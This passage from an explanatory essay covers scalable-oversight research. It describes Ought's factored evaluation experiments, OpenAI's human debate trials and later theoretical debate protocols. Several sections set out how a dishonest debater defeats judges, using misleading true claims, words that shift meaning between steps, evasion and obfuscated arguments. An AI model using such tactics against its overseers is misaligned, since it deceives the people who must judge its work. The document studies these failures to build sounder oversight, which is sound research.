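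This probably explains why the 1st percentile did best. If most judges accept most steps, the useful information comes from the few who object, and a rule that gives each of them a veto will catch more false claims. But the rule will also reject a true claim whenever one person misreads a quote. Ought thought the wide disagreement might mean participants found the task unclear, and suggested starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

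One comparison depends less on the fitted settings. Ought took the 25th percentile of the judgements for each step and looked for trees with at least one step below 25 per cent. It found nine among the false claims and one among the true ones. If there were no difference between true and false claims, nine or more of those ten trees would be for false claims less than one time in a hundred. Ought may have chosen the 25 per cent threshold after seeing the data, which would make that probability somewhat too low. Still, this is decent evidence for Ought's modest main finding that people who see one step at a time can identify implausible steps in some false arguments, although they found none in the other 16.

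### Why the verdicts were wrong

To study the errors, Ought examined the trees that were misclassified using the 25th percentile and the 50 per cent threshold. It counted 9 false positives and 12 false negatives, but the precision and recall it published for this setting imply 8 false positives, so one of the figures is slightly off. Ought listed each tree under every cause that seemed to contribute substantially, so the counts by cause overlap.

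| Error | Cause | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Judges overlooked the absence of key evidence | 8 |
| False positive | An individual step was too complex | 8 |
| False positive | The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| False positive | The root claim was not necessarily false | 3 |
| False positive | The second expert chose poor rebuttals | 2 |
| False negative | The evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 |
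| False negative | The truth of the root claim was ambiguous | 5 |
| False negative | The tree did not give clear enough evidence | 3 |
| False negative | A claim in the tree was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 |
| False negative | The intermediate claims were too specific | 3 |

The expert's own label was doubtful in eight of these trees (three false positives and five false negatives), so some of those verdicts may not have been mistakes. The experts' opinion was the only standard of truth in the experiment, and Ought recommended that several people review each root claim before anyone builds a tree for it.

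Quotes can mislead a judge who doesn't see their context. One false claim, in Ought's simplified wording, was that the film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotes from the review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who reads only these lines will probably picture teenagers. Someone who reads the whole review can work out that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, for instance because one of the activists has graduated from college.

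Ought described the general pattern with probabilities. In many trees, the false claim had a probability above 0.6 given only the quote, but below 0.1 given both the quote and the full text. Sometimes a rebuttal of 300 characters, instead of the permitted 200, would have corrected the impression. In other cases, the relevant context was scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, so no single passage could correct it.

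The judges in the activists example reasoned correctly and gave a sensible answer to the question on their screen. More training or more judges per step would not have helped, because everyone would have read the same two lines. Allowing longer rebuttals might have helped, as might a rebuttal in the expert's own words, because one sentence can say that the characters are adults and mention the college degree.

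**Missing evidence.** Another false claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement was being distributed globally despite the Chinese government's ban on the film. The four subclaims were that the reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history, emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism, describes its politically charged reception, and is excited that it is spreading despite the ban.

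These subclaims don't establish the root claim, although they seem to. They show that the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading and that he writes about its politics. None of them gives the politics as the reason for his excitement, which was in fact the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked this gap, and the second expert could not point it out because the review has no sentence to quote that says the argument is missing something.

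Unlike in the error about the activists, the judges of the root step had everything they needed on the screen. A careful reader who knew nothing about the review could have seen that the conclusion went beyond the subclaims. Ought counted such logical leaps as one source of complexity that confused judges on several trees. Seven of the nine false positives appear under both missing evidence and complex steps. The steps were short, but judges still had to weigh fine points of wording.

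Ought proposed letting a rebuttal be a claim that has its own supporting quotes and can itself be rebutted. The second expert could then have written that nothing links the reviewer's excitement to the politics. This would also have made the experiment more like a debate, since an opponent would explain the flaw and the first expert's side could answer. Each judge would still see only one step.

The false negatives often came from true claims that a review supports only indirectly. A reviewer can show that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without ever using the word. Ought gave the example of a paragraph about a film whose heroine, Ruth, suffers a series of indignities before she snaps. She puts up with an elderly racist at the nursing home where she works, a pickup truck belches smoke ahead of her in traffic, and a stranger in a bar gives away the plot of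 the book she is reading. A reader can learn little about the film's quality from any single sentence, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable.

An expert arguing that the reviewer likes this film must choose a few short quotes, each of which looks weak. The judges rightly report that the quotes don't establish much, so the weakest-link rule rejects a true claim. Ought called this a fundamental limitation of factored evaluation with small trees and expected larger trees to leave room for such nuances. It had not tried larger trees or any of the other remedies when it published its results.

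Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and chose the quotes contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 false negatives. For example, some experts wrote subclaims that were more specific than the argument required. A judge who rejects an overstated subclaim is judging correctly, even though the resulting verdict on the root claim is wrong.

### How errors add up under the weakest-link rule

Both remedies, smaller steps and larger trees, add steps, and under the weakest-link rule each added step is another chance to reject a true claim. If judges independently reject 10 per cent of valid steps, as in the earlier four-step example, they will reject a sound five-step argument about 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵) and a sound 20-step argument about 88 per cent of the time.

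Ought hoped to reach depth-5 trees, and eventually claims about whole collections of books. A depth-5 tree in which each claim has three subclaims (or, at the bottom, quotes) contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps. With the same error rate, judges would accept every step of a valid argument this size about three times in a million. To accept every step nine times in ten, they could wrongly reject only about one valid step in 1,150.

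Longer arguments don't automatically make the method better at detecting false claims, either. Suppose each flawed argument has exactly one flawed step, which the judges catch half the time. With five steps, the method accepts 59 per cent of sound arguments and 33 per cent of flawed ones. With 20 steps, it accepts 12 per cent and 7 per cent. The ratio between the two stays the same, so if there are as many sound arguments as flawed ones, precision is 64 per cent at both lengths and only recall falls. Splitting an argument further improves precision only if the smaller steps are easier to judge.

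Using more judges per step can help a great deal if their errors are independent. If five people judge each step by majority vote and each person is wrong 10 per cent of the time, they reject a valid step less than 1 per cent of the time. They then reject the 20-step argument 16 per cent of the time instead of 88. Ought concluded in 2019 that it would need several judges per step, because even skilled participants sometimes misread a question. But a vote doesn't correct errors that the judges share, and the quotes about the activists would have misled most of them in the same way.

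Ought's results allow a rough check of the 10 per cent figure. With the 25th percentile and the 50 per cent threshold, half of the true claims failed, in trees with an average of 4.2 steps. If rejections were independent and equally likely at every step, judges would have rejected each step about 15 per cent of the time. That figure overstates how often the judges were wrong, because some of the rejected steps were badly built. This makes little difference to someone who wants to use the method, since the true claim fails whether the error is in the judging or in the step.

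### What the experiment could not show

The experiment had no debate condition, and no condition in which a judge saw the whole tree or read the review, so its results don't show how many of the errors came from isolating the steps. The two quotes about the activists might just as easily have misled a judge who read the whole tree, if nothing else in it mentioned the characters' age. Judges who read the four subclaims about the banned film had the whole top step in front of them and still missed the gap.

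Ought also did not establish that depth 2 was better than depth 1. With the fitted settings, the method gave 34 correct verdicts on 49 trees at depth 2 and 33 on 51 at depth 1. Depth-2 judges had a small advantage, because those who judged a root claim could see up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges saw only 200 characters of supporting quotes, though some of the extra characters were template text that gave no new information. Depth 1 has only one step, so it doesn't split the argument. Its improvement over depth 0 shows, as expected, that people judge better with quotes than without them. The experiment found no clear evidence that more layers let people judge arguments they couldn't otherwise follow, which is the idea behind factored evaluation.

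The steps were also imperfectly isolated. Ought had a limited pool of participants, so many judged several steps of the same tree. Ought avoided this where it could, asked participants whether they had picked up context from other steps, and excluded the judgements of those who said yes. No participant saw both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of the same tree.

The claims were also not typical, because the experts who wrote them were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose and were told to write claims that a depth-2 tree would support well. Most of the claims were close to what the review said outright. Ought found the mixed results somewhat reassuring, since they suggested it had not simply picked easy claims, but it did not expect the results to hold for a broad set of claims. It also changed the judges' instructions slightly while collecting data, and recommended deciding on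 the analysis in advance next time.

### Why the series stopped

Ought did not run the experiments again. *Updates*, its list of its own publications, contains no later report on people judging isolated steps. The next entries announce 3.8 million dollars in donations and a new focus on forecasting. In a note on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ought wrote that it had wrapped up its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before it published the results and its suggestions for improving the experiments. The note gives no reason for stopping.

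Around 2023, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often comments on AI alignment proposals, commented under Evans's post that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and that the further ones Ought had talked about never appeared. He asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. By September 2025, nobody had replied to the comment.

Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) provides part of an answer. By then Ought was building Elicit, a tool for forecasts that depend more on human judgement than on statistics, such as whether the US Supreme Court would overturn a precedent. Ought called factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate "yet unproven", but expected that machines would need some such method to exceed human performance on questions without fast feedback. It also argued for automating forecasts because human work was too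 expensive at the scale it wanted, but it didn't give this as the reason for ending the experiments.

The amount of work required may still have mattered. At 7.5 judgements per step, the average at depth 2, evaluating one claim with a 121-step tree would take about 900 judgements. An experiment with 49 such trees would take more than 44,000. Before running it, Ought would also have had to reduce the disagreement it found on trees with four or five steps.

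Ought's *Delegate a forecast* presents the forecasting work as an extension of the earlier work on delegating reasoning, because both broke reasoning into smaller steps. Ought soon shifted its focus from forecasting to the research and reasoning behind it, because these were the bottleneck for many forecasting questions, as co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller explained in a reply collected in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*. Elicit became a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers, and Ought later spun it off as an independent company.

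In Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in August 2022, someone asked whether anybody still researched factored cognition apart from its use in Elicit. Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, was not sure, but Stuhlmüller named a few interested researchers, including Sam Bowman at New York University and Alex Gray at OpenAI. Ought had moved on to splitting tasks among language models. Stuhlmüller still wanted individual steps that don't share the larger context, partly to ensure that the written reasoning was complete and actually produced the conclusion.

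Ought stopped before trying rebuttals in the expert's own words, trees deeper than two levels, or a comparison with judges who see everything, so the end of the series is weak evidence about whether factored evaluation can work. Stuhlmüller later asked how far some negative results from short debates were intrinsic to supervision with a small context, and how far they came from incidental choices about how people interact with the models.

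## People debating until one claim is left to judge

In the second half of 2019, while Ought was testing isolated steps, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI tried out debate between people. Two debaters who understood some physics argued in front of a judge who understood less. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a worse answer by any means that worked. The team wanted rules under which the honest debater would almost always win. It published a first set in early 2020, and that December Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described a problem that no change of rules had fixed.

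Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that test understanding of concepts more than calculation. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same because the cube displaces its own weight in water, but most people find the question confusing. The team gave up on a question about slinkies, which are coiled spring toys, because videos showed what happens and none of the debaters could explain why.

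The team ran some debates, looked for a trick that let the dishonest debater win, changed the rules to stop it, and ran more debates. They wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, but neither write-up reports how often judges did so. Barnes said on AXRP that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had been doing, which was closer to fiddling around. This kind of work can show that a set of rules fails, since one trick that keeps working is enough, but it is much weaker evidence that a change to the rules fixes the problem.

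### From free text to structured rounds

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. Barnes and colleagues planned to show the transcripts to online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read nothing, or only one explanation of a right or wrong answer. The workers rushed, and the team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable.

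The main problem was that debaters evaded questions. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying density" meant and added a question of his own.

Barnes explained on AXRP that a cleverer judge would not solve this problem. If two physicists each accuse the other of a mistake, a judge who doesn't know physics can only guess which accusation to pursue. The rules should therefore use the debaters' knowledge of the subject.

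Barnes and colleagues therefore divided the debate into rounds. In every round, each debater has 250 characters to state a position and support it with two to four claims, and then another 250 to object to the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. This continues until nobody challenges an objection or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

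The judge decides one narrow dispute instead of weighing two long cases against each other. The arguments and objections in the last round total at most 1,000 characters, not much more than Ought's judges saw on one screen. The judge also assumes that at least one debater never lies, so he can accept anything both agree on and look for signs of a lie rather than estimate how strong each case is.

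Someone still has to choose which objection to follow. If the debaters took turns at random, a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever he got to choose, and the debate might never reach a claim that the judge understands. Later rules deduct a small part of a debater's score for each choice. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can accept several deductions, expose the mistake and win the points back, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument loses points without finding a mistake.

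### True claims with a false implication

Following one claim at a time lets a dishonest debater break a problem down in the wrong way and make only true claims that together suggest a false answer. The honest debater must pick one claim to dispute, but all of them are true.

The fix was to add a question to every round about whether the claims support the answer. Barnes and Christiano word it as which answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. An honest debater who sees a misleading implication can steer the debate to that question and explain the problem. The final judge then reads an argument about how the claims fit together, which he could not have seen from any single claim.

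Ought's false claim about the banned Chinese film had this flaw, but the second expert couldn't point it out because he could reply only with quotes. The added question would have let him do so, although the judge might still have missed the flaw.

The question constrains little beyond the judge's conclusion about the answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true claims to present, what order to put them in and how to frame them. Debaters can use that freedom to tell the judge things unrelated to the question.

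### Words that change meaning between steps

Structured rounds also made ambiguity more useful to a dishonest debater. Suppose Alice argues that, when the air escapes from a melting iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Her argument has two steps, and a different meaning of "the iceberg" makes each one work:

| Step | What a judge of that step reads | Meaning that makes it true |
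|---|---|---|
| First | When the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases. | The ice alone |
| Second | If the iceberg's displacement increases, the water spills over. | The ice together with the air inside it |

The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but it replaces displacement the air used to provide, so the total stays the same. Alice says she meant the ice alone if Bob challenges the first step, and the whole object if he challenges the second.

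As with "the treated group" in the drug trial, a judge who sees only one step cannot notice this, because each sentence is true on a sensible reading. Better judges or a majority vote among five judges would make the same mistake.

Bob can see both steps, but he has to explain the problem in 250 characters to someone who finds displacement difficult. Barnes and colleagues found that this sometimes worked but often didn't. They also couldn't penalise debaters for ambiguity, because honest debaters write ambiguous sentences too. For example, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the volume of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and it could include displaced air.

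Barnes recalled on AXRP that she first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many. Cross-examination, which came out of a conversation between Christiano and Chelsea Voss, achieves something similar.

The rules require saving a copy of each debater right after every statement. Bob can therefore ask Alice's copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air before choosing which step to attack. He attacks the second step if the copy says "only the ice" and the first if it says "ice and air". If the copy answers at random, Bob asks about ten times and shows the judge two contradictory answers. If it refuses to answer, he can rephrase the question and then quote the refusal.

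All this happens outside the main debate. The judge reads only the exchange Bob chooses to quote, at most 200 characters of question and 200 of answer. The judge no longer has to notice a change of meaning across several rounds, because the quote fixes the meaning for the one step he is judging. The same idea could be used in factored evaluation, by showing the same definition of a word on every screen where it appears.

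Language models are easy to copy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) suggests querying the same model after removing earlier debate messages from its context. Human debaters need a substitute for copying. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the original statement and replay the debate with that answer fixed, which relies on both sides acting in good faith. In another, a teammate who has read the debate only up to the statement answers the question.

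Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but they expected odd behaviour in training. A debater that wants to stay vague must be unpredictable to its opponent and still agree with its own saved copies, even though the opponent is the same model. They compared this to two teams playing rock-paper-scissors, where teammates must make the same move but cannot communicate secretly. They suspected that this game has no stable best strategy.

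### How cross-examination extends the theory

In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle more kinds of questions. The original theorem covers PSPACE, and Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends it to NEXP, the class of problems where a procedure can check a "yes" answer in exponential time, given the right evidence. That evidence may be exponentially long, too long for the judge to read.

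The gain comes from the same problem as the iceberg. Suppose Alice gives a false result for a very long computation. A full description of the computer's memory at any moment is longer than the whole debate, so Alice can only give a vague description of the memory at the halfway point. Many states that fit her description may follow from the start, and many others may lead to her result, even if none does both. Bob then cannot say which half is wrong.

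Cross-examination lets Bob ask copies of Alice, as she was at the start of the debate, about single bits of the memory. The copies don't know which part of the computation he will dispute, so consistent answers amount to a complete record that nobody has to write out. Bob uses this record to find a step that breaks the rules of the computation, and the judge can check that step because it involves only a few bits. If Alice gives one of those bits a different value, Bob quotes a copy that contradicts her.

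Like the PSPACE proof, this assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that Bob can predict how Alice's copies will answer. Barnes and Christiano had always expected real debaters to have limited computing power, but had hoped that models could use internal shortcuts to unpack just the parts of a huge argument that the judge needed. By the end of 2020 they thought this was too optimistic.

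### Flaws that neither debater can find

All the repairs so far help an honest debater who knows where the mistake is. Barnes lacked that knowledge when she played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was confident that, without friction, both must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one pipe had higher pressure and squirted further. She was fairly sure this second argument was wrong but could not say where.

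Barnes and colleagues wanted to avoid having the judge pick the perpetual motion argument for being simpler, because he would again be comparing two large arguments in a subject he doesn't understand. Debate was supposed to reduce the dispute to one small claim so that he wouldn't have to.

The December report calls a long argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither can find the few flawed steps. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

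Some honest arguments look almost the same as obfuscated ones, because they are also long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can say that there must be an error somewhere but that he can't find it, and the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found an error if there was one. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who vouches for it and another who doubts it without pointing to a mistake. Checking a step rarely helps him tell the two apart, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one.

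Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a test showing that the number is not prime and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that there is no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*, so there are none at all. At least one of those claims is false, but an honest debater who could tell which for any *X* could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range. The dishonest debater can also claim that the proof contains an error but that he can't locate it.

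They don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that an error in a fairly short proof is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence that none exists. They found no such difference in the physics questions. For problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, they produced trees of plausible claims supporting wrong answers, and the early branches gave no clue to which half contained the mistake.

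An expert may still find an argument suspicious. On AXRP, Barnes said that in mechanics she might distrust an argument because arguments about energy are usually simpler, whereas in quantum physics she would have no idea what a normal argument looks like. But a suspicion that comes from solving many problems is hard to justify to a layperson in a debate. The honest debater can know the answer but have no short chain of reasons that the judge can check.

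Irving and others had recognised years earlier that the best play might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that people can often create this situation in ordinary language and make it look like honest play. The team had written a number of such arguments and judged for itself that they would work, but Barnes said it had not robustly shown this by experiment. It also had not systematically asked other physicists to find the flaws.

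### A disagreement of four percentage points

The honest arguments were hard to judge for a different reason: the disagreements left at the end were small. Barnes and Christiano began to lay out two of these arguments as full trees of claims. One tree had around 30 claims and was less than half complete, and the other had more than 20, with only one branch followed to the end. In the final claims, which the judge decides, the largest disagreement was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent.

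The dishonest debater can therefore make the conclusion look unlikely without calling any claim false, by raising a small doubt about each one. If each of 30 claims has an independent 96 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all 30 are true is 0.96³⁰, or about 29 per cent.

To settle such a disagreement, the judge has to score probabilities. If he simply preferred whoever turned out to be closer, a debater who said 99.99 per cent about something with a 98 per cent chance would beat an honest opponent 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano use a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. One such rule scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Relative to the honest opponent, the overconfident debater then gains about 0.02 points in each of the 98 cases and loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, so the honest debater scores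 higher on average.

The same rule makes the final claim very hard to judge. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9 per cent and the dishonest one says 96. If the judge's probability determines the expected scores, the debaters break even when he is 98.9 per cent sure that the claim is true. At 97 per cent he would favour the dishonest debater, even though he firmly believes the honest one's claim. Barnes and Christiano likewise found that the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable. A layperson who has just read a few lines about buoyancy cannot reliably tell 97 per cent from 99. Ought's judges often disagreed by tens of percentage points about a single step.

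### Checking at random and checking everything

If nobody knows where the flaw is, the debaters can only search at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 10 of them. If one step is flawed, he has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. To find it nine times in ten, he would have to check 900 steps. If a quarter of the steps are flawed, the chance that all 10 checks miss is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent, so he finds at least one flaw about 94 per cent of the time.

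Random checks are therefore enough when the argument is either so short that the judge can check most of it or so robust that its conclusion is false only if many steps are. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification of either kind. In terms of complexity theory, they concluded that realistic debaters reduce the reach of debate from NEXP to MA, which is roughly the class of problems where a debater can write out a complete proof of manageable length and the judge can check it using some random choices. Theorists have since designed protocols that cover part of the gap between MA and NEXP, though the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* rejects some true claims.

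Barnes and Christiano remark that, with enough computing power, a complicated debate would be unnecessary. Both debaters would write out their entire arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge would check the many steps for flaws.

If that model checks each step separately, this is exhaustive factored evaluation with a model in place of the people. The checker will reach the flaw even though neither debater can find it. Debate's main advantage over checking the whole tree is that it saves work by following one path. Obfuscated arguments defeat that advantage, but they are a much weaker objection to a method that checks every step. A thousand judgements are expensive to get from people, but perhaps not from a model.

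The checker still has to recognise a flawed step when it reaches one. It would pass both steps of the iceberg argument unless someone had fixed the meaning of the words, and a model that imitates people would presumably be no better than they are at telling 97 per cent from 99. It must also avoid rejecting sound steps, because under the weakest-link rule even rare mistakes add up over 1,000 steps. It can check only arguments that somebody can write out in full, which excludes the exponentially long ones that made NEXP attractive.

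### Ngo's reply

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the work with the team, replied in January 2021 that the result should not discourage people much. The physics puzzles are deliberately counterintuitive and sometimes confuse even people with doctorates in the subject. People who can solve a puzzle one way often can't evaluate a different solution. Ngo therefore argued that we can learn little from confusing debates about these puzzles about how debate would work on subjects that both debaters know thoroughly. He thought experts might need only a few weeks of practice with them to refute the misleading arguments.

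He also pointed out that the debaters could not make predictions and test them. In his rough summary, people argued for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics until they began to rely on such tests. A debater who claims that the water will spill over could test the claim by melting some ice. Ngo expected testing to matter for safety, because the harmful actions people worry about have consequences someone can verify.

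Finally, Ngo objected to Barnes and Christiano's goal of finding a method that brings out everything a model knows, including what it knows by intuition. He thought this was unrealistic, since even cooperative people can't explain everything they know. He thought debate would be useful if it reliably brought out part of a model's knowledge.

The pipe debate supports his first point, because Barnes couldn't find the flaw in an argument about a subject she only partly understood. Better debaters might well have found it, but nobody had tested the arguments on them. Expertise only helps, though, if it includes knowing why each wrong approach fails. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident in many more answers than they can prove to a layperson step by step. A stronger debater could be confident in more answers and prove more of them, but it is unclear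 whether the gap would shrink. Tests help where they are quick and safe, but less so with a plan whose effects take years to appear or one that people want to reject before anyone carries it out.

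## Proofs for debaters with limited computing power

The proof that debate reaches PSPACE assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it does not deal with obfuscated arguments. From 2023 on, theorists designed protocols for debaters with realistic limits on computing power and proved that honesty is the better strategy under them. But these protocols require Alice either to write out her whole argument or to use only arguments whose conclusions still hold despite some errors.

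In these protocols, the judge sees about as little as a judge in factored evaluation, often a single step. The protocols differ in how the debaters arrive at that step.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras consider a task with a list of instructions, some of which need human judgement. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step. Bob reads her record and either accepts it or names one step as wrong. The judge then needs to check only that step and the few earlier entries it depends on.

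Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. Alice lists every study and quotes the text that justifies keeping or dropping it. If Bob objects that she dropped a sound study, people look only at that study.

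Obfuscation fails here because Alice can't leave any part of her argument implicit. To claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factors other than itself, she would need to write a line for every candidate, and there are far too many. If a record is short enough for Alice to write, Bob can check it line by line. By the theorem, for a task of *T* steps, the honest debater has a winning strategy that takes time proportional to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large *T* is. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts with a reasonable amount of work.

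The theorem covers only answers that people could check in full, given enough time. These correspond roughly to the complexity class MA, and Barnes and Christiano thought realistic debaters could not handle problems beyond that class. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates the restriction with an AI system that writes software. The system would have to explain how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

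People also disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* includes a version for noisy judgement. Alice states how likely a person is to call the study flawed, say 75 per cent. If Bob disputes this, people are asked whether it is flawed, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75 per cent.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long task. The theorem therefore assumes that if every probability shifts by at most *x*, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by less than *K* times *x*. The number of human judgements grows with *K*². Even for *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the one disputed study. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, so fewer ratings may be enough in practice. Still, the number of ratings could be far too large to pay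 for, even though it doesn't grow with the task.

During training, the debaters mostly predict what people would say, and only the disputed step goes to a real person. After training, developers would run the debate without people and trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected.

### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to claim trees in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) so that Alice would no longer have to write everything out. Alice, the "prover", splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the "estimator", states how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this at each level down to a single claim, which the judge decides. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly,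 and loses if she didn't.

Suppose a number is the product of two different large primes, so it has exactly one prime factor below its square root. Alice claims that it has no prime factor in that range and splits the range into ten intervals. Bob knows from a quick test that a factor exists, but neither of them can find it. Under the older rules, Bob would have to guess which interval contains the factor. If Alice splits each chosen interval into ten again, he would guess correctly at all three of the first levels only one time in 1,000.

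Under the new rules, Bob says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be it, so he gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice can gain only if she knows which intervals should have a different probability, and she doesn't. She picks one interval and splits it into ten parts, and Bob gives the subclaim for each part a 99 per cent chance of being true. This fits his earlier answer, because a 10 per cent chance that the factor lies in the interval leaves a 1 per cent chance for each part. Alice also gets a reward if she correctly predicts a contradiction between his new probabilities and his old one, so he has to stay consistent.

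By then, Alice's false claim has lost her almost all of the reward she could earn at the start. That reward is for agreeing with Bob's estimate of the root claim, and Bob put the chance that the number has no such factor near zero.

The theorem has two parts. First, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that needs only moderately more computation than hers and keeps her from gaining much by lying, on average over the questions. Second, if Alice is honest, can answer every subquestion in her own tree, and has a "stable" argument, she earns a guaranteed minimum payoff whatever Bob does. Developers could therefore monitor Alice's average payoff during training, and if it were below this minimum, they would know that training had not succeeded.

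Bob's reply also works against true claims, so Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one where small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the claim above them. Suppose the number really is prime and all ten subclaims are true. Bob can still say that exactly one of them is false, without saying which. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, the 90 per cent probability he gives it is only ten points off, although he was wrong about the root claim by a hundred. In the software example, Alice would need enough tests to show that her code works even if Bob doubts each test a little.

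The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him. It builds Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. Bob must also suit Alice's particular strategy, so the paper recommends updating him several times for each update to Alice.

The size of Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. Bob needs a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The factor is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten, and a 90-digit number for 99. The first version of the theorem also defined stability in a way that made the proof fail, an error that Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected.

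### How many errors a conclusion can survive

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then replaced Bob's probabilities with a random draw. In their protocol (Li et al., October 2026), Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. An aggregation rule that everyone accepted beforehand must turn those answers into the answer she gave for the claim. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he draws one subclaim at random, and they continue with that one. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

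Li and colleagues explain sensitivity with the example of an AI agent whose research paper relies on a modelling assumption. Suppose everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If she is lying about the majority, at most 49 papers meet both conditions, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a misreported paper.

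Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. One false report among those 50 is enough to overturn the majority, and checking one of them at random has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. If the rule instead requires all 99 papers to support the assumption, one false report is still enough to change the result, and the chance of finding it is 1 in 99.

| Alice's claim and the rule | False reports needed for a false conclusion | Chance of picking one | Chance over three levels |
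|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 support it, and a majority must | 17 of 66 | About 1 in 4 | About 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99 support it, and a majority must | 1 of 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 support it, and all must | 1 of 99 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to any aggregation rule. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, written ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers, a weight of 1/17 on each is enough, because any 17 weights add up to 1. The sum is 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4 by working with fractions of the papers. With 50 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50.

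Bob also uses the weights to draw subclaims, picking each with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. In the majority example all 66 papers have the same weight, but under other rules some subclaims matter more, and he should pick those more often.

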